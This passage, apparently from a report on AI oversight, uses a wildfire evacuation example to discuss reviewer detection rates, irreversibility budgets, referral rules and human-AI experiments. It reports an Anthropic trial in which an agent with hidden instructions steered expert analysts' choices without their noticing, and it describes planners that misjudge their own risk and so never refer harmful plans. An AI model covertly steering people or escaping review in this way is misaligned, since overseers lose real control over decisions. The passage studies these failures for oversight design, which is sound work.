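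The basic forecast may matter more than any of this. If the chance of fire in the canyon is 5% instead of 20%, sending the cars at 5 p.m. is worth 80 and waiting for the report is worth 76. Similarly, the OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the conventional valuations right.

### What a plan validator can establish

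Verifiability determines the detection rate, *d*, which differs between kinds of error. A reviewer might catch 90% of plans that put too many cars on the highway, since that takes only arithmetic, but 10% of plans that rest on a wrong guess about who will leave. The table uses the earlier evacuation figures:

| Error in the plan | *d* | Review beats unchecked action if *L* is above | The reviewed planner beats the paper scheme if *L* is below |
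|---|---|---|---|
| Too many cars for the highway | 0.9 | 83 | 4,155 |
| A mixture of errors | 0.5 | 149 | 831 |
| A wrong guess about who will leave | 0.1 | 745 | 462 |

Programs can do much of the easy part of checking a plan. A plan validator starts with the initial state of the world and applies the plan's actions in order. It tests whether each action's preconditions hold before applying it, then updates the state. At the end it compares the result with the goal. If the plan assigns three buses with twelve wheelchair places each to a nursing home with 40 patients in wheelchairs, the validator rejects it at the loading step. It can also reject a plan that breaks a fixed constraint, such as the highway's capacity of 1,500 cars an hour. Checking a plan this way is much easier than finding one, because the validator follows one sequence of actions and doesn't have to search through the alternatives.

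A simulator can find failures that a validator misses. It runs the plan many times with different fire speeds, traffic and departure rates, and counts how often the plan fails. However, it tests only the range of conditions its designers chose. If they assumed that 30% to 50% of residents would leave, more runs won't show what happens when 90% leave.

A formally valid plan can still be disastrous. Suppose a validator passes a town's evacuation plan because every bus exists, every road connects and the two waves of traffic never overlap. The eastern half of the town has 2,250 cars, exactly as many as the highway can carry in the 90 minutes before the western half is ordered to leave, so the plan leaves no room for delay.

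At 5 p.m. the eastern half gets its order. In the western half, people see their neighbours packing, and 40% of the cars there leave early, so the highway now has to carry 3,150 cars. The fire also cuts the highway's capacity by 14.2%, the estimate for the Silverado Fire, to about 1,290 cars an hour. At 6:30 about 1,200 cars are still in the queue, with the nursing-home buses among them, and the planner sends the western half's order on schedule. Another 1,350 cars join the queue. The plan was valid under the model's assumption that people stay home until they are told to leave.

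A validator or simulator that measures success by the wrong goal cannot reveal that the goal is wrong. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) distinguish "closed-world" tasks, which have a settled test of success, from "open-world" tasks, where people still have to work out what counts as success, which evidence to accept and who may act. They use the term *misclosure* for output that would pass a plausible test of competence but that nobody should have accepted or carried out. Their hypothesis, which they have not tested, is that more computing time helps most on closed-world tasks, and that on open-world tasks it would be better spent settling those open questions. For example, if an evacuation planner minimises the time to clear the highway by keeping people at home, another hour of computing with the same goal will not correct the plan.

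### High stakes and low verifiability

In the bottom row of the table, where the reviewer catches only a tenth of the harmful plans, adding the reviewer is never the best choice. Review beats unchecked action only when *L* is above 745, but the county's paper scheme beats the reviewed planner once *L* passes 462 and the unchecked planner once *L* passes 490. So the planner should act without the reviewer when *L* is below 490, and the county shouldn't use the planner at all when *L* is higher. With these numbers, a reviewer who catches less than about 15% of harmful plans is never worth having.

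A signature from such a reviewer adds little safety and may leave the manager to take the blame for failures they had little control over. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink, who calls such an overseer a "liability sponge" and warns that more intense oversight could come with weaker safeguards elsewhere.

Protection has to come from something other than the signature. One option is to give the planner less authority. It could draft alerts but not send them, or send them only to zones below a certain size. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance framework for military AI agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0, for something like a read-only database query, to 1, for transmitting permission to release a weapon. The agent adds up the scores of its actions and must stop for human authorisation when the total reaches the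 budget. If an alert to one zone scores 0.3 and the budget is 1, the fourth alert takes the total to 1.2. (The software should test the total *before* each action, or the fourth alert goes out anyway.)

The budget addresses the risk that many small commitments, each approved separately, can add up to a large one. Its weakness is the scoring, because how reversible an action is can change over time. Sending a bus across town is easy to reverse at 5 p.m. but may be impossible to reverse at 6, so a fixed score will be wrong for part of the evening.

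The county could also carry out the plan in stages and learn from each one. It might first order a zone with 750 cars to evacuate and count the cars reaching the highway. If the plan assumes that 40% of residents leave, about 300 cars should appear. If 600 do, the manager learns that the forecast is wrong while most of the plan is still reversible. This is another example of the irreversibility effect, and it has the same limits. In the Eaton Fire, departures from the west side of Altadena peaked more than four hours after the area's overnight evacuation order, so an early count might show very little.

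In a staged plan, some steps can proceed while others await approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends suspending only the branches that depend on the pending action. While the manager considers the canyon order, the nursing-home buses can leave by the highway. Once the manager decides, the software should recheck the dependent steps against current conditions before carrying them out, because a plan that was sound at 5:10 may be wrong by 5:40.

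An independent estimate could raise the low detection rate. For the question of who will leave, the estimate could come from records of earlier fires nearby or calls to twenty households. If it raised *d* from 0.1 to 0.5, review would be the best choice for any *L* between 149 and 831. The county should keep its paper scheme if no such estimate exists, staging is too slow, and limited authority leaves the planner with nothing useful to do.

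### Frameworks for deciding how much to delegate

Several groups have tried to turn considerations like these into general frameworks. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, list eleven features of a task that someone should consider before handing it over:

- complexity
- criticality, which corresponds to stakes here
- uncertainty
- duration
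- cost
- resource requirements
- constraints
- verifiability
- reversibility
- contextuality, meaning how much surrounding information the task requires and how sensitive it is
- subjectivity, meaning how far success is a matter of preference

Some researchers argue that highly verifiable tasks, such as mathematical proofs, can be delegated without trusting the agent, because a program can check the result. Tasks that are hard to verify need a trusted agent or expensive human oversight. Irreversible tasks with real-world effects, such as sending an email, need tighter limits on authority and liability than reversible ones, such as drafting it. For subjective tasks, a person usually has to say what they value and give feedback along the way.

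Tomašev and colleagues also borrow *span of control* from management theory, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For AI, it means the number of agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They think critical tasks may justify expensive, accurate oversight that routine ones may not. This is sensible, but their list of task features gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them. It also omits urgency, since duration covers how long a task takes, not how soon it must start.

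*Builder, Defender, Breaker* does include urgency. Its five criteria are consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure, and together they set the highest permitted level of automation. Time-criticality is the time available for a decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. If an evacuation order is useful only for the next five minutes and a proper review takes ten, the ratio is 0.5 and approval of each action isn't a real option. The county has to choose between letting the planner act without it and not automating the order. (Mars rovers face an extreme version of this, because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.)

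An action has adversarial exposure if an attacker can influence its inputs or if the action affects the safeguards themselves. For example, an attacker could post false road closures to mislead a planner that reads them from public social media, a risk that none of the other criteria would reveal. For an action to count as verifiable, the framework also requires a check independent of the model that acts. A second AI model qualifies only if measurements show that it is independent enough.

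Armesto and Kolb approach delegation through permission. Their *delegation envelope* is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. In slightly simplified notation:

*D* = { *a* : Pr[σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*)) }

An action *a* is in the envelope if it is likely enough to meet four conditions together: it addresses the right task (σ), rests on acceptable evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and falls within the agent's authority (ι). The required probability, α, never falls as the action's severity, *R*(*a*), rises.

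Suppose the county requires an 80% probability that the planner meets all four conditions before it may draft an alert, and 99% before it may send one. If the conditions are independent and the planner meets each with 98% probability, it meets all four with about 92% probability, so it may draft the alert but not send it. To send it, the planner would need to meet each condition with about 99.75% probability.

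Armesto and Kolb add that actions permitted individually aren't always permitted as a sequence. Their example is an organisation that lets someone draft a payment or approve one, but forbids the same person from doing both. Likewise, the highway can carry either half of the town in 90 minutes, but ordering both halves to leave at once creates a jam. A planner that checks orders one by one would miss this.

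The envelope gives a clearer answer than a list of features, but it depends heavily on where the probabilities come from. If the planner supplies them, an overconfident planner widens its own authority. The formula also omits reversibility, so the county would have to include it in *R*. An action inside the envelope is authorised, but Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that this doesn't make the underlying policy a good one.

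Developers and governments have also moved towards graduated autonomy, in which people make the decisions at defined points. An agent typically needs approval when the stakes are high, the action is sensitive or irreversible, the agent is behaving unusually, or it reaches a limit set by the user. It needs approval less often as it proves reliable.

Judging a planner by its track record works best for frequent tasks. If 2% of a planner's evacuation plans are harmful, there is a 36% chance that 50 in a row will be harmless. It would take about 150 consecutive harmless plans to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, and no small town has that many evacuations. A record from simulated fires could help, but only to the extent that the simulator is realistic.

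### Asking a person only when it would help

All of these frameworks send some decisions to a person and not others, so they need a way to choose which ones. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice should depend on the *value of support*, which they define as the probability that help would materially improve the result. They reject the obvious method, which is for the AI to ask for help whenever it is unsure. A planner may be very unsure which way the wind will turn, but asking a manager is pointless if the manager has no better idea.

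One approach is to have the AI ask for help as rarely as possible while limiting the *missed-support error*, which is the share of cases where the AI acts alone among those where help would have improved its output. The best rule is provably to ask whenever the value of support is above a certain threshold. Each request counts the same, so it makes sense to start with the cases where help is most likely to matter.

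The AI can't observe this value and has to estimate it. Kiyani and colleagues built an oversight program that scores each case and requests help if the score is above a threshold. It also requests help on a small random share of the remaining cases, because otherwise it couldn't detect the ones that needed help despite their low scores. It uses the results to adjust the threshold and improve the scores.

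They tested it with three language models on four tasks: medical diagnosis, questions about data tables, household robot plans and competition mathematics. Help came from stored patient data, database queries, facts about the house and a stronger AI model. As a baseline, they let each model decide for itself when to ask. The robot task is closest to planning, and the models chose badly:

| Model planning for the robot | Asked for help | Missed cases where help mattered | Random requests at the same rate would miss |
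|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 42.4% | 57.7% | 57.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.6% | 46.3% | 51.4% |

The last column follows from the first because a model that asks for help at random in 42.4% of cases will, on average, miss 57.6% of the cases where help matters. So the models' own decisions were little or no better than chance. In diagnosis, Gemini-2.5-Flash asked for help in 47% of cases and missed 53% of those where help mattered, the same as chance. It did better in mathematics, missing only 14%, but it asked for help with 65% of the problems although help mattered in about 4%.

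The oversight program did much better. At the same missed-support error as each model alone, it requested help less often in all twelve combinations of model and task, using scores learned from the content of the cases. A simpler version that relied on the model's stated confidence was unstable and sometimes requested help more often than the model alone. All three models are small or old by current standards, so newer ones may be better at judging when to request help.

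Help can also make answers worse, which the missed-support error doesn't capture. In diagnosis, extra information corrected 10.6% of Qwen's answers, yet its accuracy was 36.9% with this help and 37.4% without it. The help must therefore have changed about 11% of its answers from right to wrong.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide the work more finely. Instead of sending a whole case to a person, they send only some of the factors that go into the decision. Under a linear model, the value of asking about a factor is roughly:

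relevance to the outcome × variation in human judgement that the AI can't predict

By this measure, a county should ask the manager about factors that affect the outcome and that the planner can't predict, such as whether the residents of a particular street will leave. It shouldn't ask about road lengths, which matter but which the planner already has right, or about the wording of an alert if it has no effect on departures.

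A test of the rule used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. Language models assessed ten aspects of each paper, and the task was to predict human reviewers' average score on a 1–10 scale. When GPT-5-mini gave an overall score directly, it was off by about 1.87 points on average. It also recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Combining the AI's assessments with human judgements on only three aspects reduced the average error to 0.475, compared with 0.481 for human judgements on all ten.

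The best three aspects to ask about were originality, significance and whether the evidence supported the claims, and these were the same for every paper. Simpler selection rules did badly. Asking about the aspects where the AI and the reviewers seemed most likely to disagree gave clearly larger errors, because some disagreements are easy to correct, such as when a model always scores half a point too high.

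For this test, a language model extracted the judgements on each aspect from existing reviews, which also supplied the scores to predict, so the test probably overstates the match. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still provided 89% to 95% of the improvement from all ten.

The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. A factor that rarely comes up in past cases varies little, so the rule gives it almost no value. This could be dangerous in an evacuation. If only one past fire threatened a nursing home, a rule trained on those records might never select nursing homes as a factor to check. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always review such factors, which added one question in their tests.

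When a fixed checking budget has to cover many tasks, someone must decide how many checks each task gets. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, use a rule from survey statistics that makes the number of human checks proportional to √(*wA*/*c*), where *w* is the task's importance, *A* is the variation in human answers that the AI leaves unexplained, and *c* is the cost of a check. A task with four times the unexplained variation gets twice as many checks. Since *A* is unknown at first, the method estimates it as answers come in. It matched the accuracy of checking every task equally with up to 22.7% fewer human answers in synthetic data, but only up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey. The method improves estimates of averages, such as the share of households in each district who would leave, but doesn't stop individual bad plans.

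### When the AI misjudges its own uncertainty

When an AI chooses which plans to refer for review, a check can also fail because a harmful plan never reaches the reviewer. The share of harmful plans that the system stops is therefore the share that the AI refers multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer stops. If the AI refers 47% of its harmful plans and the reviewer stops 80% of those, the system stops about 38%.

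The errors that escape review tend to be the ones whose risk the planner underestimates. Suppose the planner refers a plan only when it estimates the risk of harm at more than 3%, which is about where review becomes worthwhile at *L* = 100. With the out-of-date road map from the earlier example, it still estimates 2% when the real risk is 30%, so it refers none of its plans. A manager who would have caught most of the errors sees none of them, and the lack of referrals looks like evidence that the evening is going well.

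*Designing for Doubt* describes how an agent that fills a gap in its information with an assumption and continues usually doesn't record the assumption or give a person a chance to intervene. If the assumption is wrong, the error is also hard to find afterwards.

Learning from experience helps only if there is enough of it. Kiyani and colleagues prove that their program keeps the missed-support error close to a chosen target in the long run, and the measured errors settled near the target in all twelve combinations. But with typical settings and random requests in 10% of the low-scoring cases, the guarantee still allows an error about 20 percentage points above the target after 10,000 cases in which help would have mattered. The guarantee also counts every miss equally, whether the planner failed to ask about a bus or about the canyon. And the program needs to know whether help improved the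 result, but a county may never learn whether it improved an evacuation.

Some referrals should therefore not depend on the AI's estimate. The county can require approval for every order that sends cars into the canyon, however confident the planner is. It can also review a random sample of the plans that the planner didn't refer, as Tan and colleagues recommend for their method. If the old map makes 30% of orders harmful, a random sample of four will include at least one harmful order 76% of the time. To recognise a harmful order, the reviewer still needs a newer map or a phone call to someone on the canyon road.

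## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Before adopting an evacuation planner, a county would want to know whether its manager decides better with the planner than without it, and how well the planner does alone. An experiment can answer both questions by giving the same cases to people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. If the AI isn't tested alone, a poor arrangement can look good. If the manager gets 60% of decisions right alone and 70% with the planner, the planner seems to be a success, but it might have got 80% right without the manager.

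Researchers call it *augmentation* when people do better with AI than without it. *Complementarity*, or synergy, is harder to achieve because the person and the AI together must do better than either alone.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons. The paper puts different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for sample size.

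People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. But the combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Comparisons | Combination against the better of the two (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of options to choose from | −0.27 |
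| Tasks that involve creating something open-ended | +0.19 |
| Person alone better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI alone better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Evacuation planning involves both, since writing a plan is an open-ended creative task and approving one is a decision.

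One example comes from experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI, and changed only the task:

| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When a person sees the AI's answer and has the final say, the result follows from simple accounting:

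accuracy together = AI's accuracy + helpful overrides − harmful overrides

An override is helpful if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and harmful if it does the opposite. Harmful overrides outnumbered helpful ones by 4 in every 100 cases in the hotel review task, but helpful ones outnumbered harmful ones by 17 in every 100 in the bird task. Both tasks left room for improvement, because if the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of the two would be correct on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds.

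Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. This unconfirmed hypothesis fits the pattern. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that helps.

The averages make combinations of people and AI look a little worse than they are. The baseline is the score of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher, and luck inflates it slightly when the two are close. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the analysis leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone.

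### Newer AI, similar results

Most of those experiments used older prediction software. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, so the analysis can update automatically as new studies appear. By October 26, 2026, it contained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and overlapped very little with the earlier set.

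People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. Only 171 of the comparisons, fewer than one in ten, included the AI alone, so most of this research doesn't show whether the person improved on the AI's work.

The margins of error around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap and the tasks differ, so the two figures are not evidence that combinations are getting worse. But the loss has persisted with more capable AI. A better model can improve the assisted person's work while raising the standard that the combination has to beat.

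Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both measures. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in the earlier analysis. These findings are hypotheses to test in new experiments, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

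### Trials of treatment plans

A treatment plan, like an evacuation plan, combines several actions and may have no single right answer, so researchers need a guide to score it. In the trial *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, experts agreed on such a guide for five written cases. The researchers then randomly assigned 92 doctors to use either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4, a language model from 2023. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case.

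An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues tested diagnosis instead of treatment and also scored GPT-4 alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 74% for doctors without GPT-4, 76% for doctors with it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Doctors who used GPT-4 gained little of its 18-point advantage, though the trial had only 50 doctors and the comparison with GPT-4 alone was a secondary analysis.

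One possible explanation is that doctors gave the chatbot too little information. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined this with chat logs from two randomised trials. Some doctors pasted the whole case, while others pasted parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short queries. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. Doctors may instead have used the answers poorly, for example by dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but Goh and colleagues didn't test this.

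In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled the evidence they found up to June 2025. Only two studies had combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, and these showed an average gain of 4.9 points for clinicians with AI. The plausible range for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so the average is very little help in predicting results at any particular hospital. In studies that tested clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together, clinicians with AI didn't always do better than AI alone.

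Better scores on written cases may also fail to improve patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are trained clinicians but not doctors, to work with or without a language model at 16 facilities in Kenya. They enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The results therefore don't establish whether AI had a modest benefit or none, and the trial had no group in which AI worked alone.

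Specialists may benefit more. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists who used a medical language model called AMIE made fewer errors overall and produced assessments that evaluators preferred. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (made-up information) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. This trial didn't test AMIE acting alone either, and the paper calls using it that way premature.

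AI has the most room to help on difficult cases, but it may do poorly on them too. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested doctors on complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without AI, the doctors chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions, or 47%, and between them they typically chose seven or eight different treatments for the same case. The researchers had picked complex cases because their AI, which gave good advice overall, did poorly on them.

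### How AI information changes a professional's plan

A score shows whether a plan improved but not how the AI influenced it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 early-career intensive-care doctors to think aloud while deciding whether to give four real sepsis patients fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, or diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Each doctor planned one case without AI and three with different AI displays. The software found the 100 most similar past patients. Depending on the display, it showed what was unusual about the case, how other doctors had treated similar patients, how those patients fared, or a recommended treatment.

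An AI display could change a doctor's plan just by mentioning an option. For one patient, a man in his seventies, all the displays mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them.

The AI could also change a doctor's plan even when the doctor didn't follow its advice. One display highlighted a woman's history of heart-valve disease, a possible reason to limit fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for more evidence and decided that the problem had resolved, so she could tolerate more fluid. That was the opposite of what the AI would have suggested. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre.

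Some doctors abandoned a plan after seeing that few others had used it. This may prevent a mistake, but it may also discourage a good, unusual treatment. The past cases all came from one large academic medical centre, so they partly reflect that centre's habits.

Sivaraman and colleagues didn't measure whether the plans got better or test the AI alone, and only five or six doctors saw each display for a given case. But their study shows that AI influences more than whether people accept or reject a recommendation, so counting how often they agree with it misses part of its effect.

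People's beliefs about what the AI is doing may also matter. *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem* (Whyte, 2025) describes a simulated crisis in which a foreign government interfered in an election. Almost 700 emergency-management and homeland-security professionals from the United States and three European countries took part, according to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte works. They faced human hackers, hackers assisted by AI, or an attack they were told an AI program had orchestrated.

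Participants facing human hackers, with or without AI assistance, generally followed their training. Those facing the AI-run attack were more likely to doubt their training, hesitate and ask for more intelligence. A small group who believed that AI could replace their profession took rash risks instead. The experiment did not randomly assign this belief, so something else about these people may explain their behaviour.

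The AI in this simulation belonged to the attacker, so the results don't show whether an AI planner would help. They suggest that a county should test its staff with the planner in the role it will have. A manager who is comfortable with a planner that forecasts traffic may behave differently once the planner runs the evacuation.

### A wildfire game that limits the choices

In most of these experiments, the person could ignore the AI. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the AI instead selects which actions the person may choose from.

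The test was a game played on a map of 100 forest tiles, some of them on fire. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the other fires may spread to neighbouring tiles. Fires that nobody puts out die after three steps. Any tile that has burned is lost, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end. To score well, a player has to think ahead about which fire would do the most damage.

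The AI is a neural network trained to estimate how good each action is. The software rescales its estimates so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It always allows the best action, and it allows any other action *a* if:

*q*(*a*) + *W* ≥ 1 − ε

Here *q*(*a*) is the action's score and *W* is a small random bonus, usually below 0.02. The setting ε controls how much freedom the player has. Suppose five burning tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.4 and 0. If ε is 0.1, the player can choose between the first two, and about 5% of the time the bonus is large enough to make the third available too. If ε is 1, the player can choose any of them. If ε is 0, the highest-scoring tile is usually the only option.

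The random bonus prevents a tiny change in ε from causing a sudden jump in average results, which makes the best setting easier to find. The search algorithm splits the range of ε in half and tests the midpoint of each half over several games. It discards any part of the range that does clearly worse than the best one, splits what remains and tests again with more games.

The best setting can't do worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, since the two ends of the range essentially reproduce them. The experiment had to test whether a setting in between would do better than both.

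Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online, who each played ten games. At the best setting, with ε at around 0.1, people playing with the AI's help did 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The game's reward counts tiles that catch fire as losses, so these percentages are roughly reductions in tiles lost. For example, if people alone lost 40 tiles, the AI alone would lose about 28.8 and the two together about 28.1. The AI alone could therefore have achieved about 94% of the improvement over people alone.

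The remaining gain is small, but players with the AI did better than the AI alone, even though the AI was much better than the players. Vaccaro and colleagues usually found losses in such cases. Restricting the choices may explain the difference. A recommendation helps only if the person knows when to follow it, and someone who overrules good advice can make a terrible move. Here the software removed the moves that the AI rated worst, so players could overrule it only when its top options were close.

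That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because it had no group in which the AI highlighted the tile it rated highest and left the others available. The sepsis experiment's lists of two or three "options to consider" resemble the game's restricted choices, but they were only advice.

A county may not see the same benefit. Straitouri and colleagues call the game a "toy" and say that studies of other, real tasks are needed. The players weren't fire professionals, and nobody's life depended on their choices. Unlike the game, a real fire may not follow known rules. Finding the best ε also takes many attempts. One demonstration of the search used 30,000 simulated trials drawn from the recorded games.

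An average can also hide rare disasters, such as when the AI wrongly excludes the only safe action. The county could let the manager override the restriction, but then the manager could make the bad choices the restriction was meant to prevent.

### What the person can add

A person can improve on the AI by judging some cases better or by having information the AI lacks, as with the manager who phones the nursing home. The wildfire game seems to have tested only judgement, since the AI worked from the game state that players could see on the map. The players still improved slightly on the AI when choosing between its top options.

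Many medical trials use written cases, so by design the doctor knows nothing about the patient that an AI can't also read. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for such cases, and *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) used 200 written scenarios. A doctor at the bedside can also examine the patient and notice that something is wrong before anyone records it. These trials fairly test reasoning from the same facts, but they may underestimate what doctors add in a hospital.

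In the intensive-care study, one doctor rejected the AI's advice to give neither fluids nor blood-pressure drugs to a woman with liver failure. The doctor suspected a related kidney condition that requires higher blood pressure, a risk that another participant wished the AI could recognise. Nobody established whether the override was right, but the doctor had a specific reason for it that the AI hadn't taken into account.

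The information also has to be able to change the decision. Suppose the town's planner offers the manager three evacuation plans, all using the highway, because it scores every canyon plan much lower. Then a deputy phones to say that a crashed fuel tanker has blocked the highway. None of the three plans will now work, so choosing among them is useless. The manager needs a way to enter the closure and have the planner score all the options again.

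Once the planner has that information, the manager loses the advantage, so an experiment's result may not hold after a county connects its planner to live road reports. The county could measure the manager's advantage in drills by giving some managers a report that the planner doesn't have and others only the planner's screen. If the managers with the report do no better than the planner alone, the county should find out whether they failed to use the information or the software didn't let them act on it.

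## Experiments on whether reviewers catch bad plans

A manager's approval protects the town only if the manager would notice a bad order and refuse it. In the review inequality, *d* is the chance that the manager would do so, and most of the examples so far use 0.5 for convenience. To measure *d*, researchers need to know in advance which actions are harmful. They can also control what the AI argues for and measure how often people accept it.

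### Analysts who followed a coin flip

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial of the second kind in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* on 50 professionals who estimate cause and effect from data.

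The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidises an advisory service, and its board wants to know whether to offer the service to every farm or close it. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, explains that the service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth keeping, but that the board never defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four choices before reaching an estimate:

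| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that didn't | Compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Which farms to cover | Only those that joined | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |

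Any of these could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. The fifth decision was the recommendation itself.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent was not allowed to falsify data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

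On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, that figure would be about 50%. When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst changed it 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed.

Afterwards, most analysts accurately recalled what they had decided, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. An official inquiry that interviewed the town's manager after a fire would get a similarly incomplete picture.

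A competent analyst could defend either option, so the analysts who deferred to the agent didn't necessarily make a mistake, and the 86% deferral rate can't be converted into a detection rate. Some may have found the agent's argument convincing, and others may have gone along because they had no strong preference. Deferral still matters, because a county that asks for a second opinion wants an independent one.

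The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. The share of analysts recommending an option was 17 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). However, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

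The same thing could happen in an evacuation. To estimate how long the highway will take to clear, the planner needs the share of the town's 4,500 cars that will leave and the share of its capacity the highway will lose. If it assumes 40% and 5%, based on the Eaton and Kincade fires, the estimate is 76 minutes. If it assumes 60% and 14.2%, based on the Palisades and Silverado fires, the estimate is 126 minutes. If the fire is 100 minutes away, only the first estimate leaves enough time, so a manager who accepts the planner's assumptions has also accepted its conclusion about whether the highway will clear before the fire arrives.

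KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a weakness because early registration stops researchers from choosing an analysis that suits the results. Late registration could hardly explain an effect as large as 86% against 50%, but it is one more reason for caution about the recommendation. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, so a fire manager with twenty years in the same county might resist more often.

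The agent had instructions to take a side. Ordinary agents have no such instructions, but they still favor some options over others. When the researchers ran the agent without those instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So two counties may agree with each other only because they use the same model.

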